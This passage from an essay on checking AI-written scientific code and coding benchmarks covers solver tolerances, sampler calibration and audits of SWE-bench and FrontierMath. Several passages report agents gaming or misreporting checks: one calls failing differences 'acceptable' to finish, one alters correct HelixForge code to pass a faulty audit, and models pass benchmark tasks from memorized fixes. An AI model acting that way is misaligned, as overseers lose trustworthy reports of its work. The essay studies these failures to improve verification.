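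Claude's solver reached "sub-percent" agreement with CLASS, which is looser than the target. Claude also reconstructed the accuracy figures for the published chart of its progress. For comparison, *DISCO-DJ I* (2023), written by specialists, reports agreement with both established solvers to about 0.1%, and *ABCMB* (Zhou, Giovanetti and Liu, 2026) reports sub-percent agreement with CLASS.

### Testing at a single point

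For a while Claude tested its solver at only one set of inputs, and Mishra-Sharma notes that this left far fewer chances to catch bugs. He doesn't say which bugs it missed, but the equations make it easy to construct one. Cosmologists describe the initial ripples in the universe with the formula

P(k) = A · (k / k₀)ⁿ⁻¹

where *k* stands for the scale of a ripple, *A* for the overall strength, *n* for the balance between large and small scales, and *k₀* for a fixed reference scale. If the test uses n = 1, the exponent is zero and the bracket equals 1 for every *k*. The solver could have a completely wrong value of *k₀* and still match CLASS to every decimal place. At n = 0.96 the error would appear at once. In the same way, a test of a universe without spatial curvature can't detect a mistake in terms that are multiplied by the curvature.

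Lesgourgues also compared CLASS and CAMB at a single set of inputs, with n = 1 and no curvature, because he expected numerical precision to vary little within the small range that observations allow. That is a fair assumption about rounding and step sizes in two developed programs, but it isn't safe for a new program that may contain a wrong formula.

Even if the new solver matched CLASS at many points, its main new feature, calculating derivatives, would remain largely unchecked. CLASS doesn't calculate derivatives, so a developer has to estimate them by running it at two nearby inputs and comparing the outputs. Suppose a small change in an input raises the true output by 1%. If the new solver is 0.1% too low before the change and 0.1% too high after it, both values meet the target, but the solver's rise is about 1.2%, which is a fifth too large. *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific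 Code to Differentiable Frameworks* (2026), on a model of the land surface, criticises an earlier translation method for omitting a check on derivatives.

### Setting a tolerance before seeing the results

A tolerance for numerical output often has two parts:

|new − old| ≤ a + r · |old|

Here *a* is an absolute allowance and *r* a relative one. MHCflurry's contributors used both. Suppose predictions range from 5 to 50,000. An absolute difference of 1 is 20% of the smallest value and 0.002% of the largest, so a single absolute limit would be too loose at one end or too strict at the other. A relative limit alone is too strict near zero, where a harmless rounding error can be a large fraction of the value.

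Requiring an exact match works when the new program performs the same operations in the same order as the old one. Computers round after each operation, so adding three numbers in a different order can change the last digit. *ForTress* (2026) reports on translating scientific programs from Fortran, a language common in older research software, to Python, with a requirement that every output match to the last bit. Some of the diagnosed failures came from the mathematical functions supplied with the original compiler, so a translation can get the science right and still fail because it doesn't reproduce the compiler maker's rounding.

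The size of the allowance should be based on evidence that exists before the new program runs, such as how closely established programs agree, as with CLASS and CAMB, or how much accuracy the intended use requires. Lesgourgues calculated that errors of 0.01% to 0.02% would change a standard measure of fit to data from the Planck satellite by only about 0.03. Changes in such a measure usually start to matter at around 1, so that use didn't require greater accuracy. The developer also has to write down which quantities the limit applies to and over what range of inputs. Mishra-Sharma's example instruction to the agent specifies 0.1% "across the entire parameter range", so a test at one point isn't enough.

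A tolerance can itself be tested. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which covers programs that calculate engineering quantities such as stress, evaluates a model's tests by whether they accept correct reference programs and reject deliberately faulty ones. The tolerance of 0.01 in the invoice example would fail this check because it accepts both the right tax and the wrong one.

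The limit on differences has to be set before the outputs are compared, because people and agents can both explain away a difference once they have seen it. Ewels found that his agent nearly always noticed when its output differed from the original program's, but then called the difference "scientifically valid" or "acceptable" and tried to finish. If the limit is already in the test, a difference that exceeds it fails regardless of the agent's explanation.

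The contributor who sped up hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes, set such a limit. Because whole assemblies are complicated to compare, he scored how well each one ordered the reads and rejected any version whose score differed from the original's by more than 10⁻¹², which allows only for rounding. This score tested one property of the assembly. On human data, the original and the faster version differed in 43 of 10.77 million overlaps between reads. He is probably right that this difference is small enough, but he decided that after seeing it, which makes it weaker evidence than meeting a limit set in advance.

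### Errors in the older program

A loop that rewards agreement with an older program will copy that program's errors into the new one. In four paired-read alignments, rustar-aligner found a better-scoring position than STAR did. One read matched its new position perfectly, while STAR had put it on another chromosome with six mismatches. These better alignments fail a test of agreement with STAR. scverse decided to keep them, but an agent told to reach 100% agreement would have had to make the program worse.

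CAMB probably has an omission of this kind. At very small scales, it predicts 0.2% less clumping of matter than CLASS does, and the 2021 comparison attributes the difference to CAMB's neglect of an effect on the speed of sound in the early gas. A solver written to match CAMB would also lack the effect and would pass every test.

Using two references helps only if they are independent. Lesgourgues wrote nearly all of CLASS from scratch, in a different language from CAMB and with different numerical methods, and he thought it very unlikely that both contained the same mistake. But both calculated recombination, the period when the first atoms formed, with the same module, RECFAST, so he limited his claim of 0.01% accuracy to a given history of recombination. *Fast and accurate CMB computations in non-flat FLRW universes* (2013) adds that agreement between solvers bounds numerical error only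 if the physics they all assume is correct.

Agents that rewrite a program are much less independent of it, since they usually read its source code. Seqera acknowledges this for RustQC and says reading the source was necessary to reproduce undocumented behaviour. For a replacement, this is mostly an advantage. Ewels argues that a rewrite with different results is a different tool and can't inherit the trust that the original has earned. Even a different way of rounding could make new results hard to compare with older studies. If the original has a bug, he would rather reproduce it in the rewrite, report it to the maintainers and fix it in the original. He wants a person to confirm the bug by hand with the original program before reporting it, because agents are too often wrong about such bugs and most maintainers are volunteers.

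Matching the old program can also be a temporary goal. scverse's *Contributing* says that rustar-aligner had to behave like STAR only until its first release and may now diverge. Where it diverges, STAR's output will no longer be a valid test, and the developers will need another way to determine the correct output.

### How much the person has to know

Mishra-Sharma was generally familiar with the science and the tools, but he is not a specialist in Boltzmann solvers, and he says he couldn't have written the program himself in any reasonable time. Because the agent had CLASS as a reference, he could leave it to work and check its progress on his phone. This suggests that running such a project doesn't require an expert.

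Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) seems at first to point the other way. The study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task at hand, not their programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. Novices' sessions ended in "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Occupation mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software jobs reached verified success, compared with 29% of those by others.

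These rates come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, but the measures of expertise and verified success overlap. The model rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify, and it counted a success as verified if there was hard evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Users who ask for tests may therefore score higher on both, even if the tests don't improve the work. Anthropic also couldn't see what happened to the code afterwards. The company has a commercial interest in the results because it sells Claude Code, though the finding that novices get much less out of it is unlikely to help sales.

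The two findings are more compatible than they seem, because most of the gain in Anthropic's data comes between novice and intermediate, and Mishra-Sharma was no novice. He knew what a solver is for, which program to trust and how to find a reasonable target. His lack of deeper knowledge still slowed the work. Claude made mistakes with conventions in the equations and spent hours on bugs that he says a cosmologist would have spotted instantly.

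Ewels had the opposite background. He couldn't write Rust, but he had built the original version of the RNA pipeline in 2016 and knew what its tools should produce. He didn't read the new code line by line but still got a program that could replace the originals. Mishra-Sharma says his solver is not ready for production use, partly because it doesn't match CLASS closely enough in every regime. A comparison with CLASS can measure those errors, but only someone who works with the models concerned can decide which ones matter.

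## Statistical samplers: checking without a known right answer

A sampler produces random numbers, so two correct runs with different seeds give different output. A rewrite therefore can't be compared with the original value by value, the way MHCflurry's contributors compared their predictions.

Samplers do much of the computing in Bayesian statistics. An analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for an unknown quantity (the parameter) before seeing any data, and a model of how the parameter produces data. The prior, the model and the observed data together determine the posterior, the distribution that describes what the analyst should now believe about the parameter. The posterior rarely has a usable formula, so a sampler draws thousands of values from it, and the analyst calculates averages and ranges from those values. The values from a faulty sampler often look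 plausible too.

### New methods for an old package

One project that Li and colleagues collected concerns bayesm, an R package that Peter Rossi has maintained since 2005. Marketing researchers use it to model how people choose between products. Andrew Bai of the University of Chicago and Andrew Ho of OpenAI had GPT-5.2 rewrite it in Rust, mostly by typing "continue" until the model reported that it had finished. They spent less than five hours guiding it.

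For each population-level parameter, the average of the new program's draws had to be within 0.25 posterior standard deviations of the original's. On data from 332 people choosing between digital cameras, the largest gap in each of four runs ranged from 0.043 to 0.237, so the new program passed. It was also at least 2.31 times as fast. The limit is fairly loose, though. If each program had produced the equivalent of 400 independent draws, chance would typically cause a gap of about √(2/400), or 0.07. A gap of 0.237 suggests that the runs contained the equivalent of far fewer than 400 independent draws, or that the two programs differ slightly.

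Two extensions followed. The first added Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that moves through the possible parameter values like a ball rolling over a surface, and NUTS, a version that sets the length of each movement automatically. The second was a port of bayesm.HART, in which a set of decision trees links people's characteristics to their preferences. Both extensions had defects at first:

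| Defect | What it got past | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| HMC and NUTS scaled their steps by the inverse of the right number | averages and convergence diagnostics, on a choice model | convergence diagnostics, on a count model |
| NUTS constructed its movements wrongly | averages and convergence diagnostics | simulation-based calibration |
| HART shrank every coefficient by one fixed constant | correlation with the original's predictions | averages, coefficient by coefficient |
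| HART rebuilt a large matrix in every iteration | any comparison of outputs | timing |

HMC should take long steps in directions where the posterior is wide and short steps where it is narrow. The agents' code returned one divided by the variance instead of the variance. In the choice model, all the parameters had posteriors of similar width, so every step was wrong by about the same factor, and the automatic step-size adjustment compensated. In the count model, one parameter's posterior was about nine times as wide as the others, so that parameter got the smallest steps and hardly moved.

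The convergence diagnostics revealed this. R̂ compares the variation between runs with the variation within them and should be close to 1. The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws would carry the same information as the sampler's draws. Bai and Ho required an R̂ below 1.01 and at least 400 effective draws for every parameter, but for the wide parameter NUTS had an R̂ of 1.018 and only 224 effective draws.

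These diagnostics could not detect the second defect, which biased a covariance parameter that helps describe how preferences vary across people. R̂ compares runs of the same program, which agree if they all have the same bias. The comparison of averages didn't cover that parameter.

The HART predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's, but correlation ignores scale. A program that shrank every prediction by 10% would still have a correlation of exactly 1. The rewrite estimated a difference of 1.91 between two groups of bank customers, compared with 2.10 in the original. Eleven of its 14 coefficients were outside the 0.25 limit, including one that was off by 1.2 standard deviations.

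The original adjusts the shrinkage to each coefficient's scale. When Bai and Ho tried tighter and looser values of the agents' fixed constant, the share of variation the model explained ranged from 0.063 to 0.272, which includes the original's 0.214. An agent with only this figure to match could have tuned the constant until the results agreed, without fixing the design error.

Bai and Ho attribute the difference between the rewrite and the extensions to how complete the reference was. Each rewritten bayesm function had an original to match, but no existing output settled all the coding decisions that the extensions required.

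### Simulation-based calibration

The method that exposed the NUTS defect doesn't need a reference program. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a "true" parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model with that value.
3. Run the sampler on the dataset and keep *L* draws.
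4. Count how many draws are below the true value. This count, between 0 and *L*, is the true value's rank.
5. Repeat many times with new true values, and plot the ranks in a histogram.

If the sampler is correct, every rank is equally likely. The reason is that the joint probability of a parameter θ and a dataset y can be written in two ways:

p(θ) · p(y | θ) = p(y) · p(θ | y)

The left side describes the simulation, which draws θ from the prior and then y from the model. The right side describes the same pairs in the opposite order, with y drawn first and then θ from the posterior given y. So for any given dataset, the true value is a random draw from the posterior. A correct sampler adds *L* more independent draws from the same posterior, so the true value is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest and so on, with probability 1/(*L* + 1) for each rank.

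This result holds for any model with a proper prior, even one nobody has analysed before. It therefore counts against the strongest version of the claim that people must supply the standard for each new task. The standard here is a theorem, and an agent can apply it to a new model without knowing the correct posterior.

### A worked example: a posterior that is too narrow

Suppose the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and a single observation y is normal with mean θ and variance 1. The posterior is then normal with mean y/2 and variance 1/2. Suppose also that a faulty sampler uses the right mean but a variance of 1/4. This mistake is easy to make. Talts and colleagues use the same model as an illustration and print the posterior's standard deviation as 0.5, which would make the variance 1/4.

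This sampler passes both a comparison of averages and an R̂ check, but its error shows up in the ranks. With the faulty sampler, the true value lands in the outer 10% of ranks, 5% at each end, if it is more than 1.645 × 0.5 = 0.82 from y/2. The true value's actual standard deviation around y/2 is √(1/2) = 0.71, so the cut-off is 1.16 standard deviations away, and a normal variable falls further out than that about 24% of the time. In 100 repetitions, a correct sampler would put the true value in the outer ranks about 10 times, give or take 3, and the faulty one about 24 times.

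Small errors take many more repetitions to find. If the sampler's standard deviation were only 5% too small, about 118 of 1,000 repetitions would fall in the outer ranks, compared with 100 plus or minus 9 for a correct sampler. Counting the outer ranks would therefore barely reveal the error, even with 1,000 repetitions, the most that Bai and Ho ran for any model. Each repetition also requires a complete run of the sampler, so the method takes a lot of computing time for slow models.

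The shape of the histogram helps identify the fault. A posterior that is too narrow produces a U shape, because too many true values land at the ends. One that is too wide produces a hump in the middle, and a biased one produces a slope. The histogram for the covariance parameter in NUTS sloped, and it became flat after the agents' code for the movements was corrected.

The check itself can produce false rejects. An earlier version from 2006 treated the true value's position among a limited number of draws as continuous. When Talts and colleagues applied it to a simple regression in Stan, a widely used Bayesian program known to be very accurate for that task, it signalled serious problems. Their method avoids this error by using whole-number ranks, but it can still reject a correct sampler. Many samplers produce draws that each resemble the one before, so a cluster of draws can fall on one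 side of the true value, which puts spikes at both ends of the histogram. Keeping only draws that are far enough apart in the sequence prevents this.

### Faults that leave the ranks uniform

A sampler that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior passes the basic version of the test. In the example, the true value and the sampler's draws both come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so all ranks are equally likely and the histogram is flat. Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025), in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, therefore recommend also measuring how narrow the posteriors are, and choosing the well-calibrated method with the narrowest posteriors.

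Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, found a more direct fix. They rank the parameter and also a quantity that involves the data, such as the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are for a given parameter value. In the example, this means comparing distances from y. The true value is closer to y than a draw from the prior about 70% of the time, but it would be closer than a draw from a correct sampler only 50% of the time. In their experiment with a sampler that returned the prior, ranking the likelihood revealed large discrepancies after a handful of simulations.

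Checking the likelihood also exposed a sampler that got each of two parameters right but missed the correlation between them. It was much less useful when the sampler ignored only one of 20 data points. The discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations, although checking the likelihood of the missing point alone revealed the fault fairly quickly. A programmer who suspected an off-by-one error would know to check that point's likelihood. Modrák and colleagues prove that every wrong posterior fails the check for at least one quantity that depends on the data, but the quantity they construct for the proof requires knowing the correct posterior.

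Bai and Ho's published histograms show parameter ranks, which wouldn't reveal a sampler that ignored the data. The comparison of averages would, because such a sampler couldn't match the original on real data. The histograms also pool all the checked parameters of each sampler, so an upward slope for one parameter could hide a downward slope for another.

The test also misses any modelling error that the sampler shares with the program that simulates the data, because the ranks are uniform when both use the same wrong model. The HART rewrite could have passed if its simulator had used the same fixed shrinkage constant. When Talts and colleagues simulated data with a much wider prior than the one they fitted, the ranks formed a clear U, but only because the two programs differed. If an agent writes both programs from the same misreading of the model, the test gives no warning, because the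 programs are not independent.

### Relations between answers

Metamorphic relations also let a tester check a program without a known right answer. A metamorphic relation states how a program's output must change when its input changes. For the sine function, sin(π − x) = sin x, so a tester can run a new sine routine on 0.4 and on π − 0.4 and compare the results without knowing the sine of 0.4. A routine that returns the cosine by mistake fails, because cos(π − x) = −cos x. But a routine that returns twice the sine passes, as does one that always returns zero. A second relation, sin²x + cos²x = 1, catches both errors if the cosine routine is correct.

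Samplers have such relations too. In the normal example, the posterior variance after *n* observations is 1/(n + 1), so each observation should raise the precision (one divided by the variance) by exactly 1. Suppose the programmer of the faulty sampler used the correct variance as the standard deviation. The sampler's variance is then 1/4 after one observation and 1/9 after two, so its precision jumps from 4 to 9. Reordering the observations, another common test, doesn't expose the error because the faulty sampler gives the same answer in either order.

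Someone has to know which relations hold. Order doesn't matter in this model, but it does in a model of daily temperatures, where each day depends on the one before. The invoice example shows how much domain knowledge a relation can contain. Reordering the lines changes neither program's tax. Merging the three lines of 0.33 into one line of 0.99 changes the tax from 0.09 to 0.10 in the program that rounds each line, but doesn't change it in the other. However, the tax should stay the same after a merger only if the rule is to round the total, so a tester who writes down that relation has already decided which program is right.

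Conservation laws provide a similar check, because they require some quantity to stay constant. Take a weight on a frictionless spring, with position x, speed v and energy (x² + v²)/2 in suitable units. The simplest simulation moves forward in steps of length h, replacing x with x + hv and v with v − hx. The energy then grows by a factor of 1 + h² at every step. With h = 0.1, it rises by 1% per step and is 2.7 times too large after 100 steps, so checking the energy reveals the error. The check would miss a wrong value for the spring's stiffness if the program used that value for both the motion and the energy. A real spring also loses energy to friction, so the person who writes the check has to know whether the energy should be constant at all.

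HMC simulates this kind of frictionless motion, and samplers use the energy error to set the step size. With the inverted scales in Bai and Ho's project, the sampler shortened its steps until the error was acceptable, so the scales would probably have passed an energy check even though the steps were too short to explore the posterior.

A check of this kind can also reject correct output. HelixForge, another project in the report by Li and colleagues, inserts known mutations into real DNA reads. An automated audit of the balance between reads from the two DNA strands raised a false alarm because of downsampling, which keeps only some of the reads. The agent then changed the main program, though the fault was in the audit.

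### Whether the model suits the data

Even a perfect sampler gives misleading answers if the model is wrong for the data. Suppose a shop receives four complaints a day on average, with a variance of 12. A Poisson distribution, the standard first choice for counts, has a variance equal to its mean, so it doesn't match this data. Simulation-based calibration would not detect the mismatch, because it fits the Poisson model to complaints simulated from that same model and never uses the real ones.

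In a posterior predictive check, the analyst fits the model to the real data, simulates new datasets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. With 100 days of complaint data, the variance of the simulated counts would hardly ever exceed 6, so a real variance of 12 shows that the model doesn't fit. The analyst still has to choose what to compare, because the average number of complaints would match very well and wouldn't reveal the problem.

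Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, measured how often such checks find an unsuitable model. They wrote 20 pairs of programs, one correct and one faulty, and ran each pair on ten simulated datasets. One fault, for example, was using a Poisson model for counts that vary too much for it. Over these 200 cases, simulation-based calibration alone flagged the faulty and correct programs equally often, 5% of the time, so it couldn't tell them apart. Posterior predictive checks caught the faulty program in 56% of cases alone and in 62% when combined with convergence diagnostics. Adding a comparison with a small library of standard models, based on how well each predicted unseen data, raised this to 78%. With the correct program as the reference, the full set of checks caught 88%.

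They also report that unit tests caught none of the faults, because they defined the tests to check only that a program compiled, ran and returned finite numbers in the right format. A test that checked the values themselves could have caught some.

Their checks still missed many faults of certain kinds. They caught only 26% of cases with a wrong link function (the function that converts a model's linear formula into a probability or a rate), because programs with this fault often reproduced the averages and spreads that the checks compared. No predictive check can distinguish two models that predict the same data but have different causal structures.

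### Test results as feedback on statistical models

Xu and colleagues then gave 15 language models different kinds of feedback in a repair loop. All the programs had faults that a reader could not find from the code and a neutral description of the task. When told which feature of the data the program failed to reproduce, the models fixed 46% of the programs. They fixed 36% with no diagnostics and 27% when told that all unit tests had passed.

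The authors conclude that a passing test makes the model less likely to repair its program. The result is statistically significant, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The prompt without diagnostics said that the program might be misspecified and asked for a correction, and every program in this experiment was faulty. Part of the nine-point difference may come from that hint. The danger remains in practice, because a loop that reports only passing tests gives the model no such hint.

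Models also make these mistakes when no faults are planted. Nine models wrote programs from neutral descriptions, and between 15% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 47% (GPT-4o-mini, a much older model) of the programs that ran used an unsuitable statistical model. Seven of the nine models then tried to repair 98 such programs. Repairs succeeded in 84% of cases with statistical diagnostics, 71% with a code review by another model, and 46% with a request to correct the program without diagnostics. These repair rates may be optimistic for ordinary use, because the loop as the paper defines it stops when a program predicts nearly as well as the known correct one, which a real user doesn't have.

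### Building samplers from tested parts

Bai and Ho's agents wrote HMC and NUTS themselves. *AI4BayesCode* (Zou, Jiang and Chen, 2026) tries to avoid that source of error by giving a coding agent a set of ready-made sampling algorithms. The agent has to translate a description in ordinary language into the right combination of them. Before writing any code, the system shows the user its interpretation as formulas and asks about anything ambiguous, such as a missing prior, which provides information that no later test of the code could supply.

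The finished code must then compile and pass more than 20 checks for common programming mistakes. The system then runs it on simulated data and applies convergence diagnostics and predictive checks. With Claude Opus 4.7, the system produced samplers that passed for all 136 models in a benchmark, within five attempts each. In a separate test, Zou and colleagues calculated R̂ between one run of the new sampler and one run of an established program. Because the two runs come from different programs, R̂ can reveal a bias that runs of a single faulty sampler would share. The typical value was at most 1.01 for 135 of the 136 models, though three had no established program to compare with.

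They also tested 80 samplers that the agent wrote with the checks on programming mistakes and the runs on simulated data turned off. Of these, 43 later passed the checks on programming mistakes, and only 28 of those passed the runs on simulated data. The other 52 did not necessarily give wrong posteriors. In one example from the paper, a sampler failed because of an error in how it represented predictions, which need not affect the posterior. Some models are also hard to sample from, so a correct program can have poor convergence diagnostics.

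Zou and colleagues warn that samplers can pass every stage and still contain silent errors. They recommend the system for exploring models quickly, but want further checks and, where possible, a comparison with an established program before anyone relies on a result.

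## SWE-bench: when the human-made tests are wrong

Most software changes can't be checked against a theorem or an older program. But a developer who fixes a bug usually writes a few tests to go with the fix. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, reuses such tests to judge AI models. Each task is a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to resolve it by writing a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

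SWE-bench runs its tests after the model has finished, so it isn't a generate-and-verify loop. But a loop that uses a project's own tests to decide what to accept has the same faults as those tests, and several groups have documented such faults in SWE-bench.

### From a pull request to a check

On the code-sharing site GitHub, users report problems in "issues". A developer responds with a pull request, which contains the proposed change and often some new tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how SWE-bench turns a resolved issue into a task with two sets of tests:

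- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the developer's fix. They show whether a patch solves the problem.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix. They show whether a patch breaks something else.

The model sees the issue and the old code but not the tests, and its patch has to pass every test in both sets.

This procedure guarantees the right verdict on only two programs, the old code and the developer's fixed version. The tests may misjudge any other program, such as a patch that fixes the bug in a different way, because the person who wrote them had one fix in mind and no reason to think about others.

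For example, in one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` argument and asked whether this was intended. The fail-to-pass test requires the function to warn that the argument is deprecated, in the exact words the developers agreed on while discussing the pull request. The issue doesn't mention a warning, and the model isn't given the discussion, so it lacks the required wording, just as it lacks the rounding rule in the invoice example.

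OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks for such faults. Three people rated each task, and the most severe rating counted. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. In total, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, which it admits was probably too many, and chose 500 of the rest for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original tests had understated what models could do.

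### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

This screening still left many faulty tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then examined whether the models or the tests were at fault for the remaining failures. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

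They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). OpenAI's summary says the tests in all 82 reject correct solutions, but its detailed account also counts problems with the task descriptions.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The developer who fixed the issue happened to write a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A patch that produces correct diagrams using a function with another name fails at the import, before the tests check any diagrams.

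In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the task didn't specify. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate issues in one function. The SWE-bench task describes only the third, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described issue correctly but still failed. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Models will keep failing tasks that nobody can fairly pass, so faulty tasks are overrepresented in a sample of failures. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. That is still well above the 5% to 10% estimated by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks. The true rate is probably higher than 16.4%, because an audit of failures tends to miss tests that are too easy to pass.

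A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't requested in the issue, and the model's reasoning included the fact that the parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models from different companies for memorized answers, and all three could reproduce details of some of the developers' fixes. On tasks like these, a pass shows that the model has memorized the fix and is little evidence that it could have written one. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

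### Strict and lenient tests in SWE-bench Pro

The day after that recommendation, the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit, done with Claude's help, of 100 random SWE-bench Pro tasks. Many of the tests were too lenient. For example, one task is to let users register on a website with an invitation and no email address. Both of its tests supply an email address, so a patch that still requires one can pass.

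Another task has a test that expects the wrong answer. The program flipt has an operator that should return true when a value is not in a list. Its developers mistakenly made the operator do the opposite and wrote tests that matched. They later fixed the mistake, but SWE-bench Pro uses the earlier tests. The test expects false for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, even though 3 is not in the list, so a model has to reproduce the bug to pass.

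OpenAI carried out its own audit in July 2026, after the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, Codex agents inspected the code and ran the tests several times for each task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) broken. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they saw the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

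There were four kinds of fault: tests that were too strict, descriptions that left out requirements, descriptions that pointed to the wrong behaviour, and tests that covered too little of the feature. The reviews differed most on the last kind, which engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the estimate of 30% is more likely to be too low than too high. Lenient tests are especially easy to overlook, because a patch that wrongly passes leaves no failure to investigate. OpenAI has an interest in the result, since it sells models that these benchmarks rank. But a commenter on the LessWrong post audited the whole set and found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That range is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it covers fewer kinds of fault.

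### What the projects' maintainers would accept

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, looked for false accepts by asking the people who decide what goes into these projects. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project's main code, without being told who or what had written it.

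The maintainers' merge rates were only about a third to a half of the models' pass rates on the tests. This gap overstates the problem, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 original human patches that METR had mixed in, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would still not be merged.

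Not all of these patches were wrong. The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the issue, because it broke other code, or because it was badly written. Tests that run a program can't detect bad writing. It may not matter to someone who only needs the bug fixed today, but it gives a maintainer who has to keep the code working for years good reason to reject the patch. Many more failures were of this milder kind with Claude Opus 4 than with the model before it.

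METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. They had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. Newer models might also do better.

The maintainers found few false rejects. They reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and they would have merged a failing patch for only one of those issues. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because a patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers asked whether a particular rejected patch was good enough to merge. METR's result is weak evidence that false rejects are rare, because the sample was small, was not random, and came from only three projects.

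### Errors in the answers to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, each with an answer that a program can check exactly, such as a large whole number. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it, and other mathematicians reviewed each problem. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gave the original estimate of the error rate as 7% and said Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

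These estimates were much too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then reviewed the problems, and the new version in June corrected 135 and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the corrected set but their ranking stayed about the same.

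A likely reason for the low estimates is that the problems take specialists hours or days. A reviewer who follows the author's solution can easily accept the same wrong step, so the review isn't independent. A model that works out the answer for itself may get a different one, which gives people a reason to look again. People supplied the standard of correctness, and models helped to find where it was wrong. This counts against the view that only people can improve a check, although Epoch still wanted human reviewers to confirm the corrections.

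### A false alarm in HelixForge

On a benchmark, a false reject only lowers a model's score. But in HelixForge, one of the projects Li and colleagues collected, the false alarm about the two DNA strands led the agent to change correct code for inserting mutations. Researchers can use HelixForge's data to test variant callers, the programs that search DNA for mutations.

Downsampling can cause such an alarm even when the insertion code is unchanged. Suppose an audit flags every position where at least 65% of the reads come from one strand. If both strands are equally common, chance alone produces such a split about 0.4% of the time with 100 reads, but about 26% of the time if downsampling leaves only 20.

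An agent can't fix this by making the insertion code more accurate. If it keeps trying, it may make the strands more even than they are in real DNA, and the audit will pass. Variant callers would then be tested on unrealistic data, so a fault in one check would spread to another. The older tool that HelixForge replaced had a similar flaw. It left a trace in the mapping quality of the reads it edited, which a variant caller could in principle use to find the inserted mutations.

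Running the audit on unedited reads, downsampled in the same way, would have shown where the fault was. If the audit also flags reads that HelixForge hasn't edited, HelixForge can't be the cause.

### Checking a check with good and bad programs

A developer can test any check the same way, by giving it solutions known to be right and looking for rejections. Every SWE-bench task already includes one such solution, the original fix, and METR confirms that all of the original fixes it used pass the tests. But the original fix will pass even a test that wrongly rejects every other fix, so the developer needs several correct solutions written independently. Two or three engineers working separately on the pylint issue would probably have chosen different function names, which would have exposed the fault immediately.

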